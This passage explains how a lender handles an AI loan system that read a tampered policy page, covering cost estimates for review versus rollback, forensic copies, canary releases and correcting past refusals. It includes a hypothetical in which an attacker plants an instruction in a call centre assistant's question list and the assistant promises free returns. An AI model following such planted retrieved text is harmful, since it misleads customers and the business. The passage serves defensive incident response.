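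The lender can act without proving tampering. The plumber loses her loan whether someone sabotaged the page or made a mistake, so the lender first needs to know whether the rule is wrong. A 15% chance of tampering understates the case for acting because it leaves out honest mistakes.

June's system refuses about 1,600 self-employed applicants a month. The old rule would have approved 600 of them, or about 20 a day. If each lost customer costs the lender $500 in profit, each day of waiting costs $10,000 if the new rule is wrong. Having staff review all 53 daily refusals, at 15 minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost about $670 a day. If reviewers caught every wrong refusal, review would be worthwhile if the chance that the new rule is wrong exceeded about 7%.

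Rolling back to May's page is cheaper than review but riskier until the lender has spoken to the credit committee. If the committee had approved the 36-month rule, the lender would be making about 20 loans a day that the committee had decided against, and it can't simply call back money it has paid out. It is better for staff to hold and review the refusals until the committee answers, which may take only a few hours. If someone had instead loosened the rule, the lender should hold approvals, because it would pay out more bad loans each day it waited.

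Before changing anything, the lender should copy the altered page, the document store and the logs. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, because the repair can destroy evidence. The lender should also lock the stolen account, or the intruder could repeat the edit. It should then check May's page against the text the committee last approved, since someone might have tampered with it earlier.

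Shutting down the whole system would usually be excessive. The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical company whose call centre assistant begins promising free returns after an attacker plants an instruction in its list of common questions. In one version, the company can't find the cause and suspends its AI entirely. In the other, monitoring detects the edit, and the assistant keeps working from a backup list. A real shop could prepare such a backup at little cost.

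Someone also needs the authority to act quickly. In CoSAI's example of how to divide duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and the legal team is consulted.

CoSAI recommends restoring functions in phases, under closer monitoring, when a system returns to service. A canary release similarly sends a small share of cases to a new version before the rest. A canary given 5% of the lender's applications would handle 500 a month. Even after a whole month, a six-point fall in the approval rate would be only about 2.7 standard errors, so replaying stored applications before the release would detect it much faster. The lender had let document edits go live immediately, so neither a canary nor a replay would have caught the altered page, and it now treats each edit as a release.

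The lender still has to correct the decisions it has already made. Staff can use its log of retrieved documents to find every application for which the model read the altered page. They can start with the refused applicants who had been in business for 12 to 36 months, including the plumber.
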